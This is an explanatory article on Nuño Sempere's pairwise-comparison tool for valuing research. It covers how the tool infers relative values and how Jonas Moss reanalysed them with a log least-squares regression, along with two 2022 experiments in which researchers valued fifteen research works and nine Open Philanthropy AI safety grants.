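# Nuño Sempere's work on estimation and Squiggle at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute

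## The problem of valuing research, and the tool Sempere built for it (2021)

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) is a small nonprofit that studies forecasting and estimation and writes software for both. Ozzie Gooen founded it in 2019, and Nuño Sempere joined in 2020, according to QURI's *About* page. Gooen's *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) says Sempere did research there full time "for a few years", and Sempere's Effective Altruism Forum profile lists some programming as well. Sempere had left by 27 May 2023, when *Team achievements*, a page about Sempere's forecasting team, Samotsvety, listed the QURI job as a past one.

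Most of QURI's audience came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the best ways of doing good. Funders with that aim have to guess what a project will be worth before they pay for it. Sempere (2022) wrote in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* that judging finished work is easier, though still tricky, and that finished work could serve as a yardstick. If a trusted group agreed on the value of past research, forecasters could predict what value the group would put on a new project, and funders could pay accordingly. Sempere expected the six researchers in that experiment to together steer several million dollars in grants.

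### Ratios in place of a unit

The obvious way to compare many things is to measure them in one unit. Health economists can compare a vaccine with a hip replacement using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life in full health. Research has no similar unit. One list that Sempere tried contained a comment on an internet forum, Daniel Kahneman's popular book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory. One could invent an "adjusted research paper" as a unit, but Sempere (2021) observed in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* that this can be messy.

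Sempere avoided the problem by asking only for ratios. A person who cannot say how much good Shannon's paper did may still be willing to say that it is worth about 50 books like Kahneman's, meaning that they would be indifferent between one such paper and 50 such books. The value of one item divided by the value of another is called a relative value, and it needs no unit. The ratios quickly get large on a list this mixed, so people who work with them often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. An item worth 1,000 times another is three orders of magnitude above it.

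Expressing value as a ratio leaves open what "value" means. A natural candidate is counterfactual value, the difference an item made compared with what would have happened without it. If somebody else would have published Shannon's results five years later, the paper's counterfactual value is the benefit of having them five years sooner, which is much less than the benefit of having information theory at all. Sempere had already argued in the series *Estimating value* for the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among everyone who contributed. In the tool, Sempere left the definition to the user. This avoided argument at the start, but two people who agree on every fact about a paper can differ tenfold if one estimates its total value and the other its counterfactual value. Some participants in the 2022 experiment did not know which kind of value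 to estimate, and Sempere resolved to specify one next time.

### How the extractor works

Sempere called the tool the utility function extractor. A utility function assigns numbers to items to show how much better one is than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that one can in principle construct such a function from a person's choices, provided the choices are consistent. Sempere complained that this was little practical help for ranking something as fuzzy as research, and that nobody had built the practical tooling. The first prototype, in Sempere's code repository for the tool (2021), dates from 6 June 2021 and could only put items in order. Four days later it could infer their relative values, and Sempere announced it that November.

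The user sees two items and says how many times as valuable the first is as the second. The answer can be 10, or 0.01 if the first is worth much less. The tool then shows another pair.

The tool uses merge sort, a standard procedure for putting a list in order, to choose which pairs to compare. Merge sort repeatedly halves the list until each piece holds one item, then joins the pieces in order. To join two ordered pieces, it compares the lowest remaining item in each, moves the lower one to a new list, and repeats. Once one piece runs out, it adds the rest of the other without further comparisons. For 15 items this takes at most 45 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 105. The saving grows with the length of the list; for 100 items, the figures are 573 and 4,950.

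Merge sort also rules out loops, in which a user places A above B, B above C, and C above A. Sempere considered this an elegant feature, which it is for producing a ranking. Loops can't occur because merge sort skips any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones. Once a user has placed A above B and B above C, the tool automatically places A above C. Users whose preferences are circular therefore won't find out, and one careless answer can leave an item in the wrong place. The tool can still reveal inconsistencies in how much more valuable a user judges one item to be than another.

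In the last step, the tool gives one item, the reference item, a value of 1. In the research lists this was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how a measure goes wrong once people optimise for it. For every other item, the tool looks for monotonic chains of comparisons that lead to the reference item, meaning chains whose steps all go up the ranking or all go down. Multiplying the ratios along a chain gives one estimate of the item's value. If there are several chains, the tool takes the geometric mean of their estimates, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers.

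Sempere's own example has an item B, a reference item A, and three chains between them:

- One chain runs through X and Y. The user put B at 3 times X, X at twice Y, and Y at 10 times A, so B is worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60.
- Another runs through N. The user put B at 5 times N, and N at 4 times A, so B is worth 5 × 4 = 20.
- The user has also compared B with A directly, and said 25.

The value of B is then (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31.

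An ordinary average would give 35, but the result depends on which item is valued in terms of the other. If A is valued in terms of B, the three estimates become 1/60, 1/20 and 1/25. Their ordinary average is about 1/28, which makes B worth about 28 A's instead of 35. The geometric mean suits ratios because it gives 31 in both directions.

### Why not compare everything with one fixed item?

A much simpler design is to pick one item and ask the user only to compare each of the others with it. Connecting 15 items this way takes 14 questions, the fewest possible, and no averaging.

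Sempere rejected comparing every item with a single fixed one because this hides inconsistency. Suppose a user thinks that A is twice as valuable as B, that A is 100 times as valuable as C, and that B is 10 times as valuable as C. These cannot all be right, since the first and third together make A 20 times as valuable as C. With all three answers, one can see the conflict, be fairly sure of the order, and put A somewhere between 20 and 100 times C. If the user had compared everything with A alone, B would have come out at 50 times C, and nobody would have learned that the user's direct estimate was 10. A different fixed item would have given a different answer that looked just as consistent.

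Sempere conceded that the fixed item is much simpler to use and that reducing noise from the beginning has some merit. Someone who needs a quick scale may prefer to answer only 14 questions, but Sempere wanted to learn how good people's numbers were, and each comparison beyond the fourteenth is another chance to find inconsistencies in them.

The launch post already contained such a case. One user judged the second-lowest item on the list to be about 50 times as valuable as the lowest, the forum comment, and the third-lowest to be 100 times as valuable as the second-lowest. These answers imply that the third-lowest item was about 5,000 times as valuable as the comment. When asked to compare the two directly, the user said about 1,000 times, a fifth of that. An earlier version of the program, run with the same items, had produced fairly different comparisons that were more consistent with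 each other. Sempere concluded that one should repeat the exercise at different times, even with the same person, to find out how noisy the estimates are.

The same three answers also show a weakness in the averaging rule. Suppose these three items were the whole list. With the comment as the reference item, the second item is worth 50, because only one monotonic chain connects it to the comment. The third is worth the geometric mean of 1,000 and 5,000, about 2,240. That makes the third item 45 times as valuable as the second, although the user said 100. With the third item as the reference, the second is worth 22 times as much as the comment, although the user said 50. The choice of reference item should affect only the scale, but it changes the ratios too. According to the documentation of *Utility Tools*, a package Sempere later split off from the web page, some items have many more chains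 than others. Items next to the reference item in the ranking have only one, so their value depends on a single answer.

A later version reduced the problem by taking each item as the reference in turn and averaging the results. Ryan Carey proposed a cleaner solution in a comment on Sempere's 2022 post. It places all the items on a logarithmic scale at once, so that the distances between them match the user's answers with the smallest possible squared error. In the three-item case, this spreads the factor-of-five inconsistency evenly over the three answers, which become roughly 29, 58 and 1,710. No item serves as the reference, and every answer counts once, whereas under the path rule a comparison on many chains counts many times.

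Combining several people's answers raised the same difficulty. At launch, Sempere suggested averaging each item's value across people, but said this could get messy and might depend heavily on the reference item.

### Objections at launch

The tool assumed that all research does some good. One of the first readers to try it asked for negative values, which was reasonable because some people in the field argue that some work is harmful. Sempere answered that "x times as valuable" behaves strangely for negative numbers. If two papers are both harmful, the one that is "three times as valuable" is three times as bad and belongs lower in the ranking. The averaging also fails, because the geometric mean of a positive and a negative number is not defined. Sempere was still working on this in June 2022. By then, users could give uncertain answers, whose averages were sometimes negative. The workaround,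 which took more computing time, was to pool the whole probability distributions into a mixture instead of averaging their means.

Complaints about the interface were easier to address. The first version had a slider on a logarithmic scale, so a user aiming for 50 might land on 51. One reader wanted to type the number instead, and Sempere soon made that possible. Sempere also worried that the ends of a slider might anchor people's answers, a real concern when the true ratio could be 3 or 3 million. Another reader wanted the words "is 5x as valuable as" between the two items, so that the screen would read as a sentence. A collaborator on the project thought the tool was a solid first step but would need serious design work before anyone could rely on it.

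The most substantial objection came from the essayist and programmer Gwern, who pointed out that statisticians have long studied comparisons, for example to rank players in tournaments. Gwern advised starting with an established method, then working from the ranking towards real quantities, and thought the interface was the hard part. Gwern's own program, Resorter, uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a strength *s* and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* at *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The program finds the strengths that best fit the user's choices. Because the model allows for mistaken choices, Resorter can recover from a careless answer, which merge sort cannot do.

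Sempere agreed about the interface but doubted that models based on which of two options a person picks suited the purpose. His doubt seems justified, because if every judge always prefers Shannon's paper to the forum comment, their choices show that the paper is better but not whether it is 100 or 100 million times better. Resorter also spaces its final ratings evenly, which is fine for sorting a reading list but discards the information about relative size that Sempere wanted. Gwern's point about noise still holds, and one can combine the two ideas by fitting a statistical model to stated ratios, much as Carey's proposal does.

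### Later versions

The launch version accepted only single numbers. Sempere had wanted to allow uncertain answers from the beginning but put this off because it was harder to program. After the 2022 experiment, the tool accepted entries such as "1 to 10", a notation that recurs throughout Sempere's work. In Squiggle, QURI's small programming language for calculating with probability distributions, "a to b" stands for a distribution with 90% of its probability between a and b, and 5% on each side. When both numbers are positive, the distribution is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median of "1 to 10" is therefore the geometric mean of its ends, about 3.2, and a long tail of high values raises the average to about 4.

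Sempere made other changes in response to participants' complaints. The tool had displayed the expected number of comparisons, which confused people who had to make more. Displaying the maximum as well did not help, so he settled for a more cautious estimate. The tool also began to ask for the user's name and show the raw results on the page, because some answers had failed to reach the server. Changing an earlier answer still required editing a data file by hand. Sempere updated the web page to version 1.0.0 on 19 June 2022, according to the commit dates in the *Utility Tools* repository (2022). By 30 November 2023 the public site had stopped working, as a reader pointed out under the 2022 post.

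## Six researchers value fifteen research works (2022)

In March 2022 Sempere published the results of giving the extractor to six researchers in effective altruism. Sempere hoped to combine their answers into a shared unit of research value for forecasters to use. This required the six to agree reasonably well, which Sempere expected.

The participants were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen. Each spent one to two hours comparing 15 works, which ranged from a forum comment about setting up a charity to Shannon's paper. The others included a stub of a wiki entry on the Center for Election Science, a post proposing that people put out coal seam fires, the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, Kahneman's book, and *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines much more capable than people. Sempere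 set the value of *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* at 1 because it seemed very good but not unattainably good, and was near the middle of the list.

### Similar rankings, different scales

The six researchers ranked the works fairly similarly. Zhang ranked a post on low-information priors (starting guesses for someone who knows almost nothing about a question) much higher than the others did, and Yagudin rated it low. Zhang wrote that post, but also wrote a critique of motivated reasoning in effective altruism and rated it lower than most of the group did. Moorhouse rated a database of organisations working on the long-term future unusually high. The group also disagreed about *Reversals in Psychology*, a list of psychological findings that later studies failed to confirm.

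The six researchers differed widely on how much better one work is than another, which a funder needs to know. Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, which makes the best work about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst. Leech's spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4 trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended his wide range after Hauke Hillebrandt, commenting on Sempere's post, cited an essay arguing that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100. Leech replied that 11 orders of magnitude were easy to find on this list. He said the wiki stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, dealt with an issue over 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying the three gives 10¹¹. One can dispute each factor, or whether to multiply them, but anyone who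 reasons this way will get a wide range even with modest inputs.

The participants also contradicted themselves. Yagudin judged one work to be twice as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third twice as valuable as a fourth. That makes the first worth 400 times the fourth, but Yagudin's direct comparison of the two gave 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but the ratio between two of the works on Leech's list was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

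Sempere postponed the shared unit. Averaging many judgments can cancel out noise, but it can also be "garbage in, garbage out", and after seeing the answers Sempere was less confident that the group's average was close to the truth. Any forecasting system would first need better ways of asking for and combining judgments. Sempere also guessed that grantmakers were just as inconsistent, which would make the problem more worth working on.

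### Moss's regression

Jonas Moss, a statistician, reanalysed the same answers that October. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, assumed that every rater has a definite value in mind for each work and reports ratios of these values with some error. Let *d*ᵢⱼ be the stated ratio of work *i* to work *j*, and let βᵢ be the natural logarithm of the value the rater has in mind for work *i*. Then

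log *d*ᵢⱼ = βᵢ − βⱼ + σεᵢⱼ

where εᵢⱼ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is the size of the rater's errors. Taking logarithms has turned a ratio into a difference, so this is an ordinary linear regression. One fixes the reference work's β at 0 and finds the other 14 values that minimise the sum of squared errors. This is the fit that Carey had suggested under Sempere's post seven months earlier, but as a statistical model it also gives a measure of each rater's noise and a margin of error for each value.

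The regression only requires that the comparisons connect all the works, directly or through other works. Otherwise, it can't determine the scale of one group of works relative to another. Loops in the comparisons do no harm, and neither does asking about the same pair twice if some time passes in between. The loops that merge sort rules out would even have given Moss some information about each rater's noise.

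The table gives each rater's noise. A σ of 0.87 means a typical answer is off by a factor of *e*^0.87, or about 2.4. The last two columns measure agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Rater | Noise (σ) | Typical error | Closest to | Furthest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla | 0.86 | 2.4 times | Gooen (0.89) | Moorhouse (0.54) |
| Zhang | 0.87 | 2.4 times | Yagudin (0.78) | Moorhouse (0.54) |
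| Yagudin | 0.87 | 2.4 times | Leech (0.91) | Moorhouse (0.47) |
| Gooen | 0.93 | 2.5 times | Sevilla (0.89) | Moorhouse and Leech (0.60) |
| Moorhouse | 1.04 | 2.8 times | Gooen (0.60) | Leech (0.40) |
| Leech | 2.22 | 9.2 times | Yagudin (0.91) | Moorhouse (0.40) |

Given errors of this size, Yagudin's contradiction looks ordinary. A loop of four answers, each with noise of 0.87, has a combined standard deviation of 0.87 × √4, or 1.74, so its two sides will typically differ by a factor of nearly 6. Yagudin's differed by a factor of 12, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which is unremarkable for an example chosen to illustrate inconsistency. *my cost effectiveness unit*, a 2026 post on the website LessWrong about comparing donations, gives the general rule that an uncertainty of *q* times in each of *n* independent factors grows to *q*^√*n* times in their product.

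Leech's gap between 10 and 50,000, by contrast, would be more than four standard deviations out at the other raters' level of noise, so it probably had a cause besides ordinary imprecision, such as a slip or a change in how Leech understood the question. Moss found that four of Leech's roughly three dozen answers fitted badly, and that removing them cut the noise from 2.22 to 0.87. This explains how Sempere could call Leech generally consistent even though the regression made Leech the noisiest of the six. The lower figure somewhat overstates Leech's consistency, since deleting the worst-fitting answers reduces anyone's noise, and Moss didn't do this for the others. For future work, Moss recommended robust regression, which automatically gives less weight to answers far from the rest.

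The regression also narrowed Leech's scale. Moss's fitted natural logarithms for Leech run from about −12 for the forum comment to 8 for Shannon's paper. That is a span of about 8.7 orders of magnitude, compared with the 12.6 that Sempere had calculated from the same answers. The regression puts the wiki stub and *Superintelligence* about 7.4 orders apart, whereas Leech had argued for 11 with a few lines of arithmetic in the comments.

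### Averaging chains against least squares

The two methods differ even with three items. The inconsistent user from the discussion of fixed reference items thinks that A is worth 2 B, B is worth 10 C, and A is worth 100 C. Sempere's rule takes the geometric mean of the two chains from A to C. The chain through B gives 2 × 10 = 20 and the direct comparison gives 100, so A is worth (20 × 100)^(1/2), or about 45 C.

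Least squares values A at 58 times C. The three answers are inconsistent by a factor of 5, and the total squared error is smallest when this is spread evenly, which changes each answer by a factor of 5^(1/3), or about 1.7. A becomes 3.4 times B, and B becomes 17 times C.

The figure is higher because the chain through B contains two noisy answers and the direct comparison only one. If all answers are equally noisy, the chain has twice the variance, so it should get half the weight. Sempere's rule gives both the same weight. The mistake gets worse with longer chains. If Yagudin's four answers were the only ones, averaging the chains would make M worth (400 × 33)^(1/2), or 115 times J. Least squares gives the direct answer three times the weight of the three-step chain, and puts M at about 62 times J.

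Sempere's idea of averaging over different routes was nevertheless close to a sound one. Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017), in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*, proved that least squares on logarithms gives a geometric mean over spanning trees instead of chains. A spanning tree is a set of comparisons that connects all the items without redundancy, so it implies exactly one value for each item. Three items have three spanning trees, each formed by dropping one of the three comparisons. Dropping the direct comparison of A with C makes A worth 20 C, while dropping either of the others leaves the direct answer of 100. The geometric mean is (20 × 100 × 100)^(1/3), or about 58.

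In practice, solving a single set of linear equations gives the same answer without listing the trees. If a user had compared every pair of 15 works, there would be 15¹³ trees, about two million billion. Bozóki and Tsyganok point out that the same equations give the voltages in a network of equal resistors, which is a good way to picture the weighting. A chain of two comparisons is like two resistors in a row, and has half the influence of a single comparison.

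They trace the least-squares approach to Thurstone in 1927 and Horst in 1932. Sempere's impression was that most existing studies either recorded only which of two things people preferred or inferred values from prices. He acknowledged that there might be relevant work he hadn't found, and there was quite a lot.

### Agreement and disagreement in the same answers

Moss was impressed by how well the raters agreed. The measure was Lin's concordance coefficient, which for two raters is

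2*s*₁₂ / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the averages of each rater's logarithms, *s*₁² and *s*₂² their variances, and *s*₁₂ their covariance. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the coefficient falls when one rater's values are higher overall or more spread out than the other's. Moss used a version for several raters and got 0.70 for all six, which can be read much like the share of variance explained by a regression. Moorhouse and Leech, who had the narrowest and the widest scales, had the lowest coefficient of any pair, at 0.40.

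A coefficient of 0.70 is compatible with the disagreements that worried Sempere. Suppose two raters have the same average and space the works in the same proportions, but one spreads them over 5 orders of magnitude and the other over 10. Their coefficient is 0.8, although they disagree by a factor of 100,000 about how much better the best work is than the worst. If two raters have a coefficient of 0.70 and their values each have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude (Leech's fitted values have about 2.4), they will typically differ on a given work by about one and a half orders of magnitude, a factor of 30 or more.

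The list included easy comparisons, which raised the coefficient. For example, nobody is likely to rank a forum comment above the founding paper of information theory. A funder usually chooses between projects that are much more alike, and a typical 30-fold difference between judges would obscure most of the real differences between those projects. Moss was right that the raters agreed on which works were trivial and which were important, but Sempere needed more than that for a unit of value.

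The difference in scales caused a problem again when combining the six runs, because in a geometric mean the rater with the widest scale has the most influence on how far apart the works end up. One commenter suggested normalising each person's logarithms first, which would remove the differences in range. That would make sense if Leech and Moorhouse saw the same differences between the works and only used larger or smaller numbers for them. But Leech had given an argument about readers and importance, and normalising would erase that disagreement without resolving it.

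Moss used a mixed-effects model to combine the raters' estimates, assuming that there is one true set of values and that each rater's values scatter around it. The 95% confidence interval for the value of Shannon's paper was 44 to 10,740 times that of the Goodhart paper. This was narrower than the range from Leech's answers alone, 135 to about 150,000, but the upper end of the pooled range was still over 240 times the lower end. A variant that allowed the raters' deviations on different works to be correlated gave 68 to 9,602. Moss suspected that neither model had the amount of uncertainty right, partly because some works may be harder to judge than others.

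### What the raters could have known

These margins of error describe how much the raters varied. Zhang, one of the six, doubted that there was much basis for the ratings, writing in a comment on Sempere's post of having "very little intuition" for the counterfactual impact of research without having thought about it deeply. That impact is mostly heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outcomes account for most of it. Shannon's paper might matter because it brought information theory sooner and so sped up or slowed down a dangerous approach to AI, and a research report might matter because it led one funder to a better or worse decision. Someone who has not traced these effects cannot intuit how large they are. Zhang added that this might just be an excuse for giving bad answers.

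Zhang's answers were among the most consistent, with a typical error of a factor of 2.4, but this does little to weaken the objection. If all six researchers judged the works by something easy to see, such as fame or number of readers, their answers would be consistent and similar to one another's even if fame were a poor guide to counterfactual impact. Averaging the answers wouldn't remove an error they all shared. Testing for such an error would require someone who had investigated the influence of a few of these works in detail, and the experiment had no such benchmark.

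Another difficulty was that "value" was undefined. Moss noted that some raters may have considered how soon somebody else would have invented information theory, while others didn't. Moss's model treats such a difference as scatter around one true value, although the two groups are answering different questions. Sempere considered asking separately about quality, value and counterfactual impact. In 2023 David Reinstein, who was looking for ways to improve The Unjournal's research evaluations, asked under the post whether anyone had a good quantitative breakdown of the value of research. Reinstein suggested using the improvement in funding and policy decisions that results from the research, but this leaves out the effect on other researchers, which was most of the effect of Shannon's paper.

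### Whether to aim for consistency

Moss advised raters not to try to be consistent. Someone who remembers earlier answers and works out what the next one ought to be is no longer giving a fresh judgment, so the result depends on the order of the questions. It also spoils the measurement of noise, because the answers then fit together thanks to the rater's arithmetic. Moss would have people respond to the two items in front of them and leave the rest to the regression. For the same reason Moss doubted that it was worth asking for ranges instead of single numbers, since the spread of a person's answers already reveals how uncertain they are. (If raters do give ranges, the regression can give less weight to the wide ones.)

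For the next round, Sempere planned a process similar to the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see or hear each other's reasons, and answer again. Participants would first adjust their own estimates to make them more consistent, and only then talk to each other. As an alternative, Sempere considered having one central authority think hard about the value of each project.

I think each piece of advice suits a different purpose, and Moss's is better for finding out what people's intuitions are and measuring how noisy they are.

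A grantmaker who has to award a grant next week wants the best available estimate, and noticing that 400 and 33 can't both be right is a good reason to reconsider.

Leech proposed that the group discuss each of the works on which their ratings diverged most, and then all rate the list again. Leech expected more of a consensus the second time, because it is hard for one person to think of every relevant fact. Someone might not have considered how few buyers of Kahneman's book have read it, or how much of the book is false. Leech acknowledged that the group may move towards whoever argues best, because people differ in status and persuasiveness.

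Another commenter, writing as So-Low Growth, cited research on grant evaluation in which sharing information made funding more conservative, because evaluators gave more weight to each other's criticisms than to each other's praise. Leech suggested keeping the ratings from before the discussion, then either awarding part of the money according to them or treating a large shift between rounds as a sign that the original rating was fragile. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes an experiment later that year in which Sempere tried a discussion round and this time told participants to estimate counterfactual value after the fact. Interest in comparing estimates has outlasted the tool. In March 2026, a commenter on *my cost effectiveness unit* cited the 15-work experiment as a reason for funders to publish their valuations,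 but was unsure whether Moorhouse's narrow range or Leech's wide one was closer to the truth.

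## Six researchers value nine AI safety grants (2022)

In September 2022 Sempere published a second experiment, in which six people estimated the value of nine grants that Open Philanthropy, a large funder in effective altruism, had made in 2018 to reduce risks from advanced AI. The grants were closer to a funder's real choices than the research works in the first experiment, and some of their results were visible after four years.

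Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again. The newcomers were the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. Sempere chose people who already knew something about Open Philanthropy's grants, because others would have needed too long to read up on them.

The grants totalled a little over $4 million. The two largest, at more than $1.1 million each, paid for AI safety research at UC Berkeley and for a fellowship. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018), the fellowship supported seven PhD students chosen from more than 180 applicants. Smaller sums went to the Oxford research group now known as GovAI, the research organisations Ought and AI Impacts, AI policy seminars at the Wilson Center, a retraining programme at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and machine learning security research at Stanford. Sempere's printed list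 leaves out the ninth grant, which Open Philanthropy describes as about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers, Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov.

### What the participants had to estimate

This time Sempere specified that the researchers should estimate each grant's relative counterfactual value, judged after the fact and expressed as a probability distribution. A grant can be worth much less than the project it paid for. If somebody else would have funded the project anyway, the grant may have achieved little, or its value may lie in the influence Open Philanthropy gained or the field it helped to start. Sempere asked for value after the fact because it is hard to estimate a grant's expected value in 2018 without being swayed by what happened later. The costs were known, so anyone who wanted cost-effectiveness could divide each grant's value by its cost afterwards.

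Two ambiguities remained. Sempere meant a grant with no effects to score zero, with no deduction for whatever else the money could have bought, but didn't make this explicit. Sempere also didn't remember telling participants whether their ranges should cover a grant's actual value or its expected value. These ranges can differ greatly. If a grant has a one-in-ten chance of doing a great deal of good, its actual value could be almost anything from nothing to a great deal, while its expected value is a single number that a person may be only slightly unsure about.

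Participants first spent 10 to 30 minutes on the question and a briefing about the grants, which included some of Sempere's own opinions. Some complained about the opinions and said they had mostly relied on the links to sources, while others found them useful. Sempere regretted including them but wasn't very worried, because he thought nobody minds if forecasters anchor on an accurate base rate. Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, disagreed. Lifland would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and pointed out that Sempere naturally considered his own opinions accurate.

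### Two methods that disagreed

The participants then spent 20 to 40 minutes making two separate sets of estimates. They made the first with the extractor, which now accepted ranges. One set of answers is preserved in Sempere's *input links*, a data file that labels them as Jaime's, meaning Sevilla's. It contains 20 comparisons, each with a reason. For example, Sevilla put the fellowship at 400 to 1,000 times the value of the Stanford grant because the fellows had produced work on interpretability and the Stanford project didn't seem to have led to anything substantial.

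Sevilla's ranges were often too narrow to be consistent with one another. Sevilla judged the fellowship to be worth 10 to 20 times the AI Impacts grant, and the Oxford grant 20 to 50 times the fellowship. Multiplying the two makes the Oxford grant worth roughly 250 to 800 times the AI Impacts grant, but Sevilla's direct answer was 20 to 100. Moss's analysis of the first experiment, which put Sevilla's typical error at a factor of 2.4, suggests why. Errors of that size alone would justify a 90% range whose top is 17 times its bottom, but the top of "10 to 20" is only twice the bottom.

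Wide ranges caused a different problem. The file stores each range's mean, which for a wide lognormal is far above the median, and the final ranking follows these means. Sevilla wrote that MIRI's potential new hire was worth more than Ought's research, and entered Ought's value as 0.1 to 5 times MIRI's. The median of that range is 0.7, which matches Sevilla's written judgment, but the mean is 1.4, so Ought came out above MIRI.

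The same thing happened at the top of the list, where the scholarships came first. Sevilla valued them at 0.01 to 10 times the Oxford grant, with a median of 0.3 and a mean of 2.9. If the tool had shown the two grants in the opposite order, the same opinion would have been entered as "0.1 to 100", and the mean would have put the Oxford grant at 29 times the value of the scholarships. In Sempere's saved output for the nine grants, the scholarships have a 90% interval from about 8 to 330,000, but a few extreme samples raised their mean to nearly 1.5 million and determined the winner.

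The second method was a hierarchical tree, which groups similar grants into clusters. The participant compares each grant with a reference grant in its cluster, then compares the reference grants with one larger item, a year's work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one completed tree, *relative value comparisons within clusters public* (2022), the fellowship is worth 0.5 to 5 times as much as the Berkeley grant, which is worth 0.005 to 0.5 years of Christiano's work. Multiplying the medians gives the fellowship a value of about 0.08 years of his work, or one month.

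Like comparisons with a single fixed item, this tree uses the fewest answers possible, here nine, so a mistake can't show up as a contradiction. It puts the Stanford grant at 10 to 100 times the value of Ought's, and Ought's at 0.05 to 1.5 years of Christiano's work. That gives the Stanford grant a median of nearly nine years, far more than any other grant in the tree, although Sevilla's answers had put it last. This may have been a sincere opinion, or somebody may have entered the ratio upside down. The participants did not yet have the diagram Sempere later used to display the results, and one of them found the tree painful to fill in.

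Five people completed both methods, which gives 45 pairs of 90% intervals, each pair from one person about one grant. In 19 pairs (42%), the two intervals did not overlap.

| Grant | Amount | People whose two intervals did not overlap (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, machine learning security | $100,000 | 4 |
| Ought | $525,000 | 3 |
| Oxford (GovAI) | $429,770 | 2 |
| Cohen and Krasheninnikov scholarships | about $159,000 | 2 |
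| MIRI retraining programme | $150,000 | 2 |
| AI Impacts | $100,000 | 2 |
| Wilson Center seminars | $400,000 | 2 |
| AI fellowship | $1,135,000 | 1 |
| UC Berkeley | $1,145,000 | 1 |

Sempere was very surprised, and with reason. If a person's ranges correctly reflected the size of their errors, and the errors in the two methods were independent, two equally wide 90% intervals would fail to overlap about 2% of the time, or in one case in 45. Nobody's intervals overlapped for every grant. One participant's failed to overlap for one grant, and another's for six.

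Sempere then showed the participants both sets of results and asked for a best guess, rescaled so that each person's values added up to 100. The sixth researcher had skipped the tree and gave no figures at this stage. The fourth gave 71 to the Oxford grant and 21.2 to the scholarships, leaving less than 8 for the other seven grants. By these figures, the Oxford grant was 3.3 times as valuable as the scholarships but cost 2.7 times as much, so it was only about 1.2 times as valuable per dollar.

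### Agreement after an hour's discussion

Sempere held the discussion about a month later, having put it off partly because the first estimates agreed poorly. The participants spent an hour going through the grants one at a time and talking about their disagreements. The second researcher missed it and only read the notes. Everyone then made a final estimate by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants, which some found easier and less painful than comparing pairs.

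The researchers' final estimates mostly agreed. For the Oxford grant, all six intervals included the values from 48 to 54. One ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another from −16 to 54, while the other four had lower bounds between 20 and 48 and upper bounds between 90 and 233. Many participants gave one grant most of the total value, and several other grants were widely considered close to worthless. Participants still disagreed about how much harm a grant could do.

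Overlap is a weak test of agreement when some of the intervals are this wide. The widest would overlap with almost any positive estimate on a scale where all nine grants add up to about 100. If it is treated as a lognormal, its median is 10 and its mean is about 500, so it is unclear whether the researcher thought the grant provided a tenth of the total value or several times the total. The interval that begins at −16 includes the possibility that the grant did harm. Sempere nevertheless thought that most of the final ranges were too narrow, since many spanned only one order of magnitude, and suspected that some people had estimated expected values.

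The final data also contained errors. One commenter noticed that the third researcher's interval for the fellowship, 250 to 320, did not include that researcher's own median of 35. The combined interval for the same grant went down to −73, although no individual had gone below −2.4. How much the discussion changed people's minds is also hard to tell, because the researchers accidentally gave means before it and medians after it.

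Sempere took the agreement as a weak sign of accuracy, partly because of Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two rational people who start from the same assumptions cannot knowingly go on disagreeing about a probability. People who share what they know should therefore move closer together, and a group may well improve its estimates by deferring to whoever knows most about each grant. But group pressure also produces agreement, as Sempere acknowledged, and so does a shared briefing that contains the organiser's opinions. A participant who had become sceptical of pairwise comparisons attributed the agreement to common sense and to people moving points between grants, and little of it to the comparisons.

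The design can't separate these explanations, because the final round came after a discussion, took place a month later and used a different way of answering. A comparison group that divided the 100 units a second time without talking would have shown how much the discussion contributed. Sempere proposed testing accuracy by having a separate group, or one person with good judgment, value the grants independently. Without such a test, the agreement is evidence that six people could reach similar views of these grants in an hour, and the 19 misses are better evidence of how much each of them knew beforehand.

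### The cost of valuing every grant

Sempere estimated that the experiment took 20 to 40 hours of work. Five or six participants spent 2 to 5 hours each, and the organiser spent 2 to 4 hours on preparation, 2 on hosting, up to 2 on reminding people, 4 to 15 on writing up, and a few minutes on payments. Sempere entered these ranges in Squiggle and divided the total by nine, which gave 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant. (Dividing 20 and 40 by nine gives 2.2 and 4.4. The published figures imply a total of 23 to 44 hours, which Sempere had apparently rounded.)

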